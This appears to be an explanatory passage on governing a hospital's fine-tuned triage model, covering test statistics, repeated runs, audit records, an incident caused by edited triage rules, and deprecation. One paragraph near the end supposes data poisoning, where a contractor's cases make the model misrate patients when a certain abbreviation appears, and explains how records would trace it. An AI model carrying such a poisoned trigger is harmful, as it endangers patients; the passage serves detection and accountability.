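Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a closed model on 8,000 past cases to help nurses in its emergency department. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and the model suggests one of five levels of urgency and gives a short reason. The nurse makes the decision. The software also adds the hospital's written triage rules to each prompt.

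Before using the assistant, the hospital tests it on 1,000 urgent cases that it kept out of the training data. The assistant rates none of them as non-urgent. If the true rate of this mistake is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The probability of seeing no such mistakes in $n$ cases falls to 5 per cent when the mistake rate $p$ is about $3/n$, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 cases. The hospital treats 6,000 urgent patients a year, so a perfect test result is still compatible with up to 18 such mistakes annually. A named clinician has to decide whether that is acceptable, given that a nurse checks every suggestion.

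The hospital also runs each test case several times, because a model on a provider's servers may give different answers to the same input. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), which tested models that look for personal details in clinical notes, one method's accuracy score ranged from 0.890 to 0.942 (1 is perfect) even with identical inputs and the randomness setting at zero.

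The table lists the records the provider and the hospital would need. A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Stage | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer, base model, method and settings | Purpose of the change, who requested it, the previous version |
| Data | The training file and its fingerprint, screening results | Source of each case, who removed names and checked the urgency levels |
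| Training | Job identifier, seed, software version, finished weights | The same job identifier, linked to the request |
| Testing | Subjects, number of requests, scores and pass mark | Test cases, results by age group, differences between repeated runs |
| Approval | Who released the model, how any flag was resolved | The clinician who accepted the remaining risk |
| Use | Model and filter versions, flags | Model version, prompt, triage rules, suggestion and nurse's decision for each patient |
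| Withdrawal | Date, reason and notice given | Fallback procedure, patients whose cases need review |

A regulator would need only the request, both approvals, the test results, and a way to confirm that the model identifier refers to the weights the provider stored. If the assistant counted as a medical device in the United States, the hospital or its supplier could also describe regular retraining in a predetermined change control plan.

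Six months later, the assistant rates a man with chest pain as non-urgent, and a busy nurse accepts the suggestion. The provider's records show no change to the weights or filters since release. The hospital's records show that someone replaced the triage rules the evening before, and that the new document leaves out a line about chest pain. Nobody had fine-tuned the model, so the provider's checks on training could not have prevented the error. The hospital restores the old rules, repeats its tests and uses its log to find the 43 other patients the assistant rated using the faulty document.

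The records could also have pointed to the training data. Suppose the mistake happened only when a nurse used a certain abbreviation, and every training case with that abbreviation came from the same contractor. The hospital could then suspect data poisoning, remove the contractor's cases and train again. The provider could search other customers' files for the same examples, but only if it had kept those files.

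Later, the provider announces that it will shut down the base model in three months. The hospital needs four months to retrain and test a replacement. Unless it can buy dedicated capacity for the old model, its nurses will have to work without the assistant for at least a month, so they need to stay in practice.
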